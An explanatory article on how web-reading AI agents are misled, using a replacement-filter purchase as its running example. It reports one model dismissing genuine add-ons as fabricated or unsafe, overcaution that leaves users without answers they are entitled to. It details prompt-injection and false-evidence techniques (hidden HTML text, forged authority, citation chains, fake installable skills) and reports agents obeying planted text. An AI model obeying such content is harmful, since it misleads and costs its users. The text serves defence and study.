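# Data integrity failures in AI agents that act on unverified web content

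## What data integrity means for an agent that reads the web

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each step based on what it has read so far. On its own, a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, can only produce text. With tools, it can search the web, open pages, send email, install software and spend its user's money. Many of the pages it reads come from people the user doesn't know, and nobody has vetted them. If an agent acts on a page that is wrong or forged, it may make a bad purchase or write a false report. Security engineers have long called this kind of problem a failure of data integrity.

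### An errand, step by step

Suppose a user gives an agent their refrigerator's model number and asks it to find and order a compatible replacement water filter. The agent searches the web and opens five results: the refrigerator maker's support page, a large marketplace's listing with customer reviews, a comparison article, a forum thread and a small shop's product page. The pages agree well enough on a part number, and the small shop has the lowest price. The agent saves a note that this shop stocks the right filter, so that it can skip the search next time, and pays with the user's stored card.

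Barath Raghavan, a computer scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, describe agents in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025) with a scheme that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised for fighter pilots: observe, orient, decide, act. The agent observes when it receives the search results and the pages. It orients when it interprets them, for instance by taking the part number in the forum thread to be the current one. It decides on the small shop, and it acts when it saves the note and pays. Then the loop starts again with whatever the action brought back, such as an order confirmation. (To say that an agent reads or believes something is to describe its behaviour; nothing in the security problem turns on whether a model has beliefs as a person does.)

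An agent consists of a model and ordinary program code. The model receives a single sequence of text, the context, and writes a continuation. The code scans that continuation for a tool request, carries the request out and adds the result to the end of the context. The model then runs again on the longer text. So the context holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and everything the agent has fetched, one after another. The model has no other information except what it learned in training.

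A search agent often can't read the full text of a page. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that, at each step, either issues search queries or stops and returns an answer. Each search result has an address, a title, a snippet (the short summary under the title on a results page) and, when available, the text of the page. For roughly 30% of the genuine results stored for the paper's tests, paywalls and anti-scraping measures left only the snippet. A site's owner can supply the snippet's wording, so an agent may judge the small shop on two lines of the shop's own advertising.

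Other agents operate a browser. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), the agent receives an observation of the page at each step and returns a browser action, which changes the page and produces the next observation. A browser agent can take in more of a page than a human visitor does. *LoginTrap* (2026), a study of phishing against such agents, lists the ways a site's content reaches them: visible text, the underlying HTML, the accessibility version of the page, the rendered image, and the sequence of steps the site leads its visitor through.

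A reading channel is any route by which outside content enters the context. In the filter errand, the reading channels are the search engine and the page reader. An acting tool is any tool that changes something outside the model, such as the payment tool. Saving a note also counts as acting, although it looks harmless, because the agent will read the note months later when it orders the next filter.

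Strangers can easily get content into an agent's context. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) put help pages for 56 tasks on independent public domains and let a coding agent search and browse freely through Bing. The agent retrieved the new page in 46 tasks and followed its guidance in 43, about three-quarters of the total, although it had no history with any of these sites. In ten tasks, similarly titled pages ranked higher and the agent never found the target. In the other three, it found the page but was cautious about outside advice on a company's internal operations. The pages in this public test contained only genuine help, so the figures show how often the agent found and followed them, not how often harm resulted.

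### A narrow and a broad sense of integrity

Textbooks divide computer security into confidentiality, integrity and availability, which Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer explain for lay readers in *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (2025). In the water filter purchase, confidentiality means that nobody else learns the user's card number, availability means that the shop's site loads when the agent needs it, and integrity means that the part number, the price and the shop's name are right.

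Sources disagree on how much "right" should cover. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *data integrity* narrowly, to mean that nobody has altered the data without authorization in storage, during processing or in transit. One variant it lists also rules out accidental change and loss. The US statutory definition, which NIST also reproduces, includes authenticity and non-repudiation, meaning that a sender cannot later deny having sent something. Schneier, in *The Age of Integrity* (2025), goes much further and asks that data be correct from collection, through every use and change, until deletion.

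A commenter under that essay, Clive Robinson, objected that integrity is the wrong word for this. He argued that garbage transmitted unchanged has kept its integrity, and that the problem with what goes into AI systems is mostly whether it was true to begin with. He is right about the older usage, but that usage is too narrow for an agent. A false part number can reach the agent unchanged and still get the user a filter that leaks. For an agent, data have integrity if they come from their stated source, nobody has altered them without authority, and they are accurate enough for their use. The last condition allows errors that don't affect the errand, such as a wrong filter weight on the shop's page.

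### Origin, alteration and truth

That definition combines three questions that Robert Shirey kept separate in his *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007). He reserves "data integrity" for whether data have changed, and uses "source integrity" for whether the source deserves trust and "correctness integrity" for whether the information is accurate and consistent. He tells other authors not to use "correctness integrity" without defining it, because the term is neither well known nor precise. Another entry, "data origin authentication", covers checking that data come from the source they claim. Shirey points out that this check depends on the data being unaltered, because nobody can verify where a message came from if someone has changed it on the way, but whether the message is true is a separate question from its origin or alteration.

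The five pages in the filter errand show that a page's accuracy is a separate question from where it came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. The refrigerator maker's support page may be genuine and unaltered, yet list a part that the company replaced two years ago. The forum answer may be correct even though nobody can trace the pseudonym behind it. A fraudster could copy an accurate compatibility table onto a site that falsely presents itself as the maker's.

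The padlock in a browser, which many people take as a sign that a page is safe, means that the connection uses HTTPS, the ordinary web protocol inside an encrypted channel called TLS. Under the current standard, Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), the server always proves its identity to the visitor, only the two endpoints can see the data, and an attacker cannot modify the data in transit without detection, even with complete control of the network. These strong guarantees partly establish where the data came from and whether it was altered.

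HTTPS verifies that a server belongs to whoever holds a certain domain name. A swindler can register a name one letter away from a well-known shop's and pass the same check. The check also doesn't cover the people who write on a site, such as a marketplace's reviewers. *It's a TRAP!* bases its tests on copies of six services, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn, because such platforms have many places that users can edit, such as reviews, comments and profiles. HTTPS protects a page from alteration only in transit. If an intruder edits a small shop's page on the shop's own server, HTTPS delivers the edited version.

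TLS does not assure that a website's content is true, and its designers never meant it to. The banner on NIST's site explains the lock narrowly, as meaning that the visitor has safely connected to the .gov website.

### Where integrity can fail

Schneier's essay *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (2025) sorts failures by where they occur in a system and names four kinds of integrity.

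- Input integrity concerns the quality and authenticity of what enters. On the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018, faulty sensor data led an automated flight-control system to push the nose down again and again until the aircraft crashed. A wrong compatibility table does the same to the filter errand, at lower stakes.
- Processing integrity means that a system turns inputs into outputs correctly. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program calculated thrust in pound-seconds and another expected newton-seconds. An agent fails in this way if it reads a correct page and mixes up two similar part numbers.
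- Storage integrity covers information at rest and in communication. In 2023 a corrupted database file forced the US Federal Aviation Administration to halt all departing flights. The agent's counterpart is the saved note about the shop.
- Contextual integrity asks whether information flows as the people concerned would expect. The essay's example is a smart speaker that uses family conversations to build advertising profiles. An agent would offend against it by handing the user's home address to the comparison site, which needed only a model number.

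Contextual integrity is close to what most people call privacy, and it has less to do with bad web pages than input, processing and storage integrity do. Those three are harder to separate in an agent than in an aircraft. Schneier classes prompt injection, in which planted text hijacks an AI system, as a failure of input integrity because the text comes from outside. But the harm also requires the model to treat the text as a command, which is a processing failure. If the agent then saves the result to its memory, the same page has also caused a storage failure.

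### Instructions that an agent obeys, false evidence that it believes

Corrupted input reaches an agent in two forms that call for different defences. In indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in content the agent will read, so that it follows those instead of its user's. An example is a marketplace review that orders any AI system to buy from a named shop. False evidence is untrue content that contains no instructions but leads the agent to a wrong belief or choice, such as a review that falsely says the shop's filter fits a particular refrigerator.

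Michael Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, compares two advertisements from a site that sells airline tickets at £100. One tells the reader to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, a command that software looking for commands could detect. The other promises a 90% refund three days after purchase. Any honest shop could make that offer, and it is harmful only if the seller is lying. An agent that never considered such offers would be useless for shopping, so its designer cannot simply tell it to ignore them. Schlichtkrull calls the use of such material an attack by content, and notes that the web is already full of scams, propaganda and misleading advertising written to fool people.

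A model may resist one form of planted text, such as an instruction, and fall for another, such as a false factual claim. Chen and colleagues tested this by hiding text in the machine-readable parts of otherwise harmless pages. One version contained an instruction to the agent, and the other contained a made-up factual statement in the same places. The attack success rate, the share of runs in which the agent recommended what the attacker wanted, averaged 0.3% for the instructions and 2.4% for the false facts across 13 models. Much of the gap comes from one model, Gemini-3-Flash, which followed the instruction in one of 44 tasks and was misled by the false facts in eight. Eight of the 13 models fell for neither. These results are weak evidence that false facts are more effective than instructions, but they do show that a model's resistance to false claims can't be inferred from its resistance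 to instructions.

Some attacks are borderline cases of false evidence. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) concerns data that an agent trusts without checking, such as the labels it uses to tell one button on a page from another. Typical web agents assign these labels in order of appearance, so an attacker can predict them, plant a forged label in the page's content and make the agent click the wrong element. The paper confirms the weakness in three working agents, including Claude in Chrome. A forged label contains no instruction, and no human reader would recognise it as a claim about the world, but it counts as false evidence because it is untrue content that leads to a wrong choice.

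An agent can act on false data even when nobody meant to deceive it. Schneier counts a system's failure to guarantee the accuracy of its data as an integrity breach, even if nobody manipulated anything. Shirey's entry on corruption likewise lists human error, faulty hardware or software and natural disaster alongside deliberate tampering. A page can also become wrong because nobody has updated it. If the forum answer was right when it was written, but the refrigerator maker has since changed the fitting, the agent orders the wrong filter, just as it would if a fraudster had posted the number. Unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, an attacker can choose the product, the wording and the likely search terms to target agents, and can try again when the first page fails.

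### Three claims about agents on the open web

Raghavan and Schneier make three claims that this kind of evidence can support or undermine. The first is that agents inherit corruption from their inputs, so errors in training data, a web page, a saved conversation or a tool's description carry through into what the agent does. The second is that reading at the scale of the web makes the failures equally large, or "Web-scale AI means web-scale integrity failure." The third is that each added ability brings added exposure, or "Every capability corrupts." The first claim would be wrong, or at least overstated, if agents usually noticed bad input and discarded it. The second requires one error to mislead many agents together through something they share; many agents making separate mistakes would not be enough. The third may be too strong, because some capabilities can help an agent catch errors,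 such as a tool that checks a part number against the maker's current catalogue.

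## How text on a page becomes an instruction

Suppose the small shop in the filter errand adds a sentence to its product page that tells any AI system reading the page to order ten filters instead of one. That sentence can change the order, even though the shop has no access to the user's account and hasn't changed the agent's code, because of how the agent's software prepares a page for the model.

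### From the shop's server to the next action

The code first requests the page from the shop's server. The reply begins with response headers, short technical fields that browsers don't display, and continues with the page's HTML. At this stage the code has a record of which domain sent the reply, but not of who wrote each sentence in it.

The code then converts the page into a form the model can use. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares four common forms. Plain text is the page with its HTML tags removed. The HTML form keeps the tags, comments and scripts. The raw response also includes the headers. A snapshot describes the page after a browser has rendered it, with cues about which parts are visible or clickable.

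An HTML file contains text that browsers don't display to a human shopper, such as programmers' comments and metadata for search engines. A site can also hide ordinary text with styling, for instance by matching its colour to the background, shrinking it to a pixel or covering it with another element. Text extractors generally discard the styling and keep the words, so the hidden text comes out looking just like the product description beside it. Khodayari and colleagues collected real injections and found about 70% in parts of the page that browsers don't display. Of those in ordinary page elements, styling hid 59% and only 5% were visible to a person. Most of the rest had disappeared by the time the researchers loaded the page.

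Once the page is in usable form, the agent's code adds it to the model's context, after the developer's instructions and the user's request. A tokenizer splits all of this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. The model uses the number to look up the token's embedding, a list of values that represents the token, in a table. In a standard model, the word "order" has the same entry in that table whether the user typed it or a shop planted it on the page.

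Most chat models receive special tokens that mark where one party's text ends and another's begins, including the boundary between the user's request and the fetched page. But these tokens affect the output only to the extent that training has taught the model to respond to them. The page's address may also appear in the context as tokens. The code that fetched the page verified that the text came from the shop's server, but that verification isn't part of the model's calculation.

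The model generates the agent's next action one token at a time. It computes p(next token | *s*, *u*, *d*), the probability of each possible next token given the developer's instructions *s*, the user's request *u* and the fetched page *d*. The software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again, until the output contains, say, a request to the payment tool for ten filters. Any token in *d* can raise or lower the probability of that request. Usually the user wants this, since the price on the page should affect what the agent does, but a command on the page can affect the output in the same way.

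### Why a database can keep data apart

Databases had a similar weakness. Suppose a shop's search box builds a command in SQL, the standard database language, by pasting in whatever the customer types. A customer who types a fragment of SQL can then change what the command does, an attack called SQL injection. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query. The shop's program sends the command with an empty slot in it, and the database parses the command before the customer's text goes into the slot. The database compares that text with product names and never parses it as SQL, so the method works without anyone having to recognise hostile input.

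A language model has no such slot. A database command fixes what will happen to the data before the data arrive, whereas a model processes *s*, *u* and *d* together in one fixed function. Obeying an instruction and taking in a fact are both effects of earlier tokens on later ones, and there is no separate parsing step from which a developer could exclude the page. A developer can write "treat the following as data only", but that sentence is more text in the same sequence, and the model may not follow it.

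The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. In the early, direct cases, someone typed text into an application built on a language model to override its developer's instructions. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form and demonstrated it on the chat feature in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The indirect form expanded the range of possible attackers from an application's own users to anyone who could put text where the application would read it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, credit the Greshake paper and a 2022 paper by Perez and Ribeiro with formalising the distinction between the two forms.

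Later attacks on agents have followed the same pattern. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and traces all the attacks it covers on agents' use of tools to one cause, "principal trust inversion". Roughly, this means that outside content gains authority that belongs to the agent's user or developer. This diagnosis fits the mechanism, but the claim that it explains all of these attacks calls for some caution because Chu classified the papers without a second reader.

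### Remedies inside the model

The simplest remedy changes only the text around the page. The code puts delimiters around fetched content, and the developer instructs the model not to obey anything between them. Microsoft's "spotlighting", which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists among the company's defences, develops this idea. One version inserts a special mark throughout the untrusted text, so that the reminder isn't only at the edges.

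An attacker can get around a simple delimiter by putting a fake closing delimiter in the page, so that the planted text after it seems to come from outside the page. Developers can prevent this by reserving certain tokens as delimiters and deleting them from everything the agent fetches. The delimiters then correctly mark where the fetched text begins and ends, but the model may still follow instructions in that text, because delimiters can't stop it from doing so.

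Training can make the model respond to the boundary more consistently. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an "instruction hierarchy", in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything that arrives through a tool. The training examples include conflicts between the levels, and the model learns to give the answer it would have given without the lower-ranked instruction. OpenAI has since begun training its models against successful injections found by an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra continues this approach and is the company's most robust model so far. This training changes the model's parameters, and therefore the probability that it will follow a planted instruction, but the model still receives instructions and web content as a single sequence.

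It has also worked better against users than against web pages. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in OpenAI's tests and on 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The two sets of attacks differ, so the comparison is rough. The gap probably exists because an agent can't ignore all instructions in what it fetches. In *The Long Con on the Web*, the coding agent did its job by following help pages from domains it had never seen. A model has to learn to follow a page's installation steps but refuse the same page's suggestion to install something else. Ranking instructions by source can't separate the two, because both come from the same page.

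Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested instructions that fit the user's task closely. The seller of one product attached text to it that told an otherwise honest assistant to keep the product in focus, relate it to what the assistant knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The seller knew nothing about the user and changed none of the product facts, so the assistant supplied the personal reasons to buy. With GPT-5 as the assistant, simulated users approved the seller's product more often than with neutral text in all 18 combinations of agent environment and user model. The average gains in the three environments were 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points. Real shoppers might be harder to persuade than language models playing shoppers. Still, the experiment is a reason not to rely on a model to notice that an instruction is out of place.

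A deeper remedy changes the model's embeddings. Egor Zverev and colleagues began in 2024 by proposing a way to measure how well a model separates instructions from data. They placed a small probe task among the instructions in some runs and among the data in others, and checked whether the model carried it out. Their separation score is the share of probes the model ignores in the data, counting only those it carries out when they appear among the instructions. None of the models they tested scored high, and better prompts or extra training either helped little or made the model less useful.

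Their later design, ASIDE, rotates the embedding of every data token by a fixed angle before the model processes it. "Order" in the shop's page and "order" in the user's request therefore start out as different lists of values. The agent's code decides which tokens to rotate, so a page's author can't forge or remove the mark by choosing different words. ASIDE raised the separation score without making the models less useful, and they resisted injection better in benchmarks even without special safety training. But the later layers learn from examples how to handle rotated tokens, so nothing guarantees that they will treat those tokens as data. ASIDE also requires retraining, and its basic form only separates data from instructions, so the refrigerator maker's manual and an anonymous review get the same rotation.

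### What page structure changes

Ordinary web pages contain some clues about which text is out of place. To test whether models use these clues, Khodayari and colleagues selected 100 different injections from those they had found on real sites, along with the surrounding pages. They gave each page to 13 models in all four forms, asked for a summary, and read all 5,200 outputs by hand.

The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of the plain-text runs, compared with 1.1% each for HTML and snapshots and 0.2% for raw responses. On plain text, the smaller models complied 8.0% of the time and the other groups between 2.4% and 3.4%.

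According to the researchers, a page's HTML structure helps the model recognize hidden text. If a sentence is inside an HTML comment, or next to a rule that sets its size to zero, the model has evidence that the sentence isn't part of what visitors see. Stripping the tags removes that evidence and makes the planted sentence look like ordinary page text.

Failed runs explain part of the difference. The model produced an error instead of a usable summary in 20.3% of HTML runs and 25.8% of raw-response runs, often because the page was longer than it could take in, and a failed run could not show compliance. Excluding the failed runs raises the HTML compliance rate only to about 1.4%, still well below the rate for plain text. Snapshots offer a cleaner comparison because only 3.5% of those runs failed, and compliance was just as low as with HTML. Some of that protection may still arise because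 a snapshot describes the rendered page and can leave out concealed text, so the model never receives it.

In the filter errand, a developer who gives the agent only bare text discards evidence that the page's structure already provides. A snapshot keeps much of that evidence and is shorter than raw HTML, but the evidence helps only against concealed text. If the shop puts its instruction in an ordinary visible paragraph, the structure around it looks normal.

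A model can recognise an injection and still follow it. The commercial models in the trials pointed out the planted text in about a quarter of their runs, far more often than the small models did. But in six runs across the whole experiment, a model identified the malicious instruction and complied anyway, for example by switching to German.

These rates don't measure the risk to an agent that buys things, because the models only wrote summaries and had no tools. Most of the injections were also stock phrases that told a model to drop its task and do something unrelated, such as print random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues suspect that this crudeness contributes to the low compliance, and they expect better-tailored injections to follow.

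### When the attacker can try again

Public contests attract attackers who tailor their text. In one run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, across 41 scenarios involving tools, code and computer screens. An attempt counted if the model took a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, the model's final answer also had to show no sign of the attack, because that answer is often all a user reads.

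At least some attacks succeeded against every model, including SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist injection. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and capability and robustness were only weakly correlated. Successes accumulated at a steady pace throughout the contest, so there is no sign that the participants were running out of ideas.

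The participants saw the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a dishonest shop wouldn't have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their figures as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single planted text, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

Fixed tests err in the other direction because they use attacks that have already been collected, and developers can train against those or similar attacks until the score looks good. An attacker starts from the finished defence and can see which attempts fail, change them and concentrate on the remaining weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which adaptive attacks got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

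Repeated attempts make a prompt injection much more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with a single attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred, about thirteen times the single-attempt rate. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The attempts are evidently not independent, because the attack succeeds quickly in some situations and takes many more attempts in others.

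The Astra system card and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggest that newer models resist prompt injection better. The table combines their figures with VentureBeat's for Opus 4.6 and shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
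| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, with safeguards | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

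Gray Swan, a security company, ran the contest. The OpenAI and Anthropic models may have faced different selections of attacks and different safeguards, so the table shouldn't be used to rank the two companies. Comparisons within one company are safer, and both show a steep fall from one model to the next. The setting matters as much as the model. Opus 4.6 often gave way to attacks when it operated a graphical interface, but it withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

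In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its failure rate of 0.21% is far lower than the 8.5% in Gray Swan's test. Some of the gap arises because OpenAI averages over single attacks, while Gray Swan allows fifteen attempts. But fifteen independent attempts at 0.21% would produce a failure rate of only about 3%. OpenAI's test also relies on GPT-Red, the automated attacker it uses in training, and a model may well resist a familiar attacker better than an unfamiliar one. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks were a fixed set from contests held months before Astra's release, and nobody had adapted them to Astra.

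Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder, which notes that Anthropic was testing the model in its own software. This is a real improvement on Opus 4.5, which let through 8.0% of the attacks from an adaptive attacker in Anthropic's browser tests, or 1.4% with safeguards outside the model. But zero failures in 129 cases can't establish a rate of zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, the true rate could still be a little over 2%, and attackers don't choose at random.

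Automated attackers can outperform human contestants. OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Results from a human contest can therefore understate what a more persistent and practiced automated attacker can do, even when the contestants get generous information about the target.

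## How false claims lead to wrong decisions without any instruction

A dishonest shop can also win the filter order with false evidence alone, for instance by falsely claiming on its product page that its filter fits the user's refrigerator. Training a model to refuse planted commands doesn't help here, because the page contains none.

### From search results to a conclusion

The agent in the filter errand chooses pages by their titles and snippets, compares what it reads, and either searches again or acts on what it has gathered. A false claim can enter at any step. The shop's snippet can include a claim of fit that appears nowhere on its page, or the page can contain a wrong compatibility table. Several pages can repeat the same wrong part number, and the agent may take the repetition for confirmation. When it takes notes, the agent can also shorten "one shop claims that this filter fits"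 to "this filter fits", and later steps then treat the claim as fact.

According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models more often adopt a wrong answer from an outside source if they already consider that answer likely. A part number that is wrong by one digit is therefore more dangerous than an absurd one.

Even true pages can mislead an agent. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added factual documents that answered a slightly different question from the agent's. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across 12 pairings of model and benchmark, and by 17.3 points in the worst case. In the filter errand, such a document would be a correct page about the next refrigerator in the maker's range.

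### Forged authority and false consensus

Chen and colleagues compared hidden instructions with hidden facts as part of a larger test called SearchGEO. They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which password manager to use. Each model answered every question once from genuine Google results and six times with different planted content, for a total of 308 runs per model. The planted content promoted a product or service that the researchers had made up. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended it, even with a caveat such as "consult a professional". No model recommended the made-up product or service when it had only genuine results.

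| What the attacker planted | Planted pages | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction to the agent | 1 | 0.3% |
| Snippet that makes a claim the page doesn't contain | 1 | 1.2% |
| Hidden false fact | 1 | 2.4% |
| Forged authority, such as an invented medical journal | 1 | 14.2% |
| False consensus among apparently separate sources | 3 | 24.8% |
| Chain of sources that cite one another | 3 | 37.2% |

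In the false consensus attack, an institutional brief, a forum thread and a news article might all recommend the same product without mentioning one another. In the citation chain attack, an apparently authoritative page makes the claim, a review cites that page, and a forum post cites both. These two attacks used three pages each, while the forged authority attack used only one, so some of their advantage may come from the amount of planted text. The gap between any of the three attacks and the hidden instruction is much too large to be explained by the amount of text.

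Forged authority works because the agent has little besides the text itself to show who wrote it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* also found that naming a source changes how much weight a model gives a message, even if nothing authenticates the source.

Success rates varied even more between models than between attacks. Across all six attacks, they ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini-3-Flash, which recommended the invented product in 72.7% of the false-consensus runs. Sonnet often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini, at 0.8%, searched only 1.36 times per question on average and seems to have relied mostly on its training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched the most, at 4.90 times per question, yet 9.1% of the attacks on it succeeded.

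The citation chain also succeeded more often on consumer technology (65.7% of runs) than on finance (18.2%). Perhaps agents are more likely to name a brand when answering a question about software than when giving standard investment advice.

Counting only recommendations understates the attacker's influence. In 15.0% of cases where the citation chain failed, the answer still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim. The models were also poor at detecting their own errors. On consumer technology, they gave their corrupted answers an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1, while an outside model that had no information about the attack gave the same answers 0.30.

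GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages and judged the answers while also being one of the 13 models tested, which is a weakness of the design. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with every judgment it rechecked, and when it rewrote a sample of the pages, at most one of GPT-5.4-mini's 308 results changed. So using GPT-5.4-mini as writer and judge probably doesn't explain its low rate.

### Fake software and rejected products

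A bad recommendation does more harm when it comes with a command to run. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, can be extended with add-ons called skills. Chen and colleagues asked the two most resistant models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to recommend a skill for each of ten high-stakes jobs, such as running a payroll, and planted three pages in favour of a skill that didn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the fake skill all ten times and supplied the exact command to install it, while Claude never recommended it. In 18 cases across three families of agent software, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 fakes, the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude again accepted none.

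The test ended with the recommendation, but an agent with permission to run commands could have gone on to install the skill. GPT-5.4-mini also did far worse here than in the main test, where its rate was 0.8%, which shows that a good score on one subject is a poor predictor of performance on another. This is probably because the model knows the established password managers and can fall back on them, but has learned hardly anything about add-ons for a new program and so had to rely almost entirely on the search results.

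Claude had a perfect score, but when the search results were all genuine, it failed to give a useful answer in any of the ten cases, and in eight it dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. Some of Claude's refusals seem to have been due to the stakes of the job. When Chen and colleagues rewrote four scenarios so that the skill would only read information, such as flight prices, the false dismissals fell from 80% to zero, although three-quarters of the answers were still useless. Claude also made no false dismissals in a few checks on other agent software and ordinary programming tools, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw.

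A model that rejects whatever it doesn't recognise will have an attack success rate of zero when the attacks promote invented products. It will also reject an honest small shop that sells the right filter at the lowest price. The attack success rate is therefore a poor measure of a model's judgment unless the same test includes genuine products that the model should accept.

### Claims the model could have recognised as false

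Deep research agents plan an investigation, run many searches and write a long report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to two such open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and ran each with three models. For every task, they devised a false conclusion and generated documents to support it, using a framework they call MisKnow-Agent. One task was to work out how to simulate a catalyst in an electric field when its orientation is uncertain. The planted documents described a nonexistent setting in a chemistry program, claiming that it was new, solved the problem and was already used by 92% of research groups in the field.

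None of the reports adopted the false conclusion when no documents were planted. With one planted document, an average of 54.7% did. Reports that only mentioned or refuted the claim were not counted as adopting it.

The same models could tell that the documents were misleading. Zhu and colleagues first gave each document to five models with search tools, and kept it only if all five judged it misleading. Three of those models then ran the research agents, so lack of ability can't fully explain the failures. The unanimous verdict doesn't measure how well models detect falsehoods in general, because the researchers dropped any document without one. A model asked to check one document will look for the chemistry program's new setting and find that it doesn't exist. A research agent finds the same document while collecting material for an answer, and nothing in its task makes it check that claim.

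Timing had a large effect. When up to three planted documents appeared in the first search results, 40.5% of reports adopted the false conclusion. The share was 44.2% when they appeared in later searches and 85.5% when they arrived after the final search, immediately before the agent wrote its report. Later searches can contradict early documents or crowd them out, but no search follows the last ones. In the filter errand, the agent likewise reads the shop's own page last, just before paying.

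The same false claim misled the agents in 61.0% of reports when it appeared in a document that looked like a research paper, and in 37.5% when it appeared in a short social post. Attributing the paper to a little-known institution instead of a prestigious one lowered the rate from 61.0% to 46.2%, even though the writing was equally good. The agents gave some weight to a document's apparent source, but anyone can copy the format of a research paper or invent an institution.

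### One false article at the top

In those tests, the models could use what they already knew to resist a claim. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, removed that advantage. They generated four fictional worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and wrote questions about them. They discarded any question that GPT-5 could answer without searching, which left 587. Agents could search and read for up to 100 rounds. In half the runs, one false article appeared at the top of the first search results, while all the truthful articles remained available.

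Accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% for GPT-5, from 48.4% to 16.7% for OpenAI's o3, and from 27.2% to 3.8% for GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these figures don't indicate current error rates.

One question was about the maximum penalty under a fictional law. At least four articles gave the right figure, $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited an invented study, and called the right figure a common mistake. GPT-4o read only this article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still gave the false figure.

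The search traces show that the conflict hardly changed the agents' behaviour. GPT-5 used its tools 6.45 times per question without the false article and 6.61 times with it. Some failures followed only one or two tool calls, but more calls didn't always help. In one run, GPT-5 made 162 calls and still put a series of events in the wrong order.

People using the same search tool did far better than the agents on a sample of 50 questions, scoring 98% without the false article and 93% with it. (Fifty answers marked right or wrong can't yield exactly 93%, so that figure must be an average or an approximation.) The researchers warned the participants that some articles might be plausible but false, and told the agents in their prompt to be sceptical and compare sources. Because the sample is small and comes from a single fictional world, Shah and Ozgur present it only as a check that the questions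 are answerable. It is good evidence that they are, and therefore that the agents had the information they needed.

### Newer models and more convincing pages

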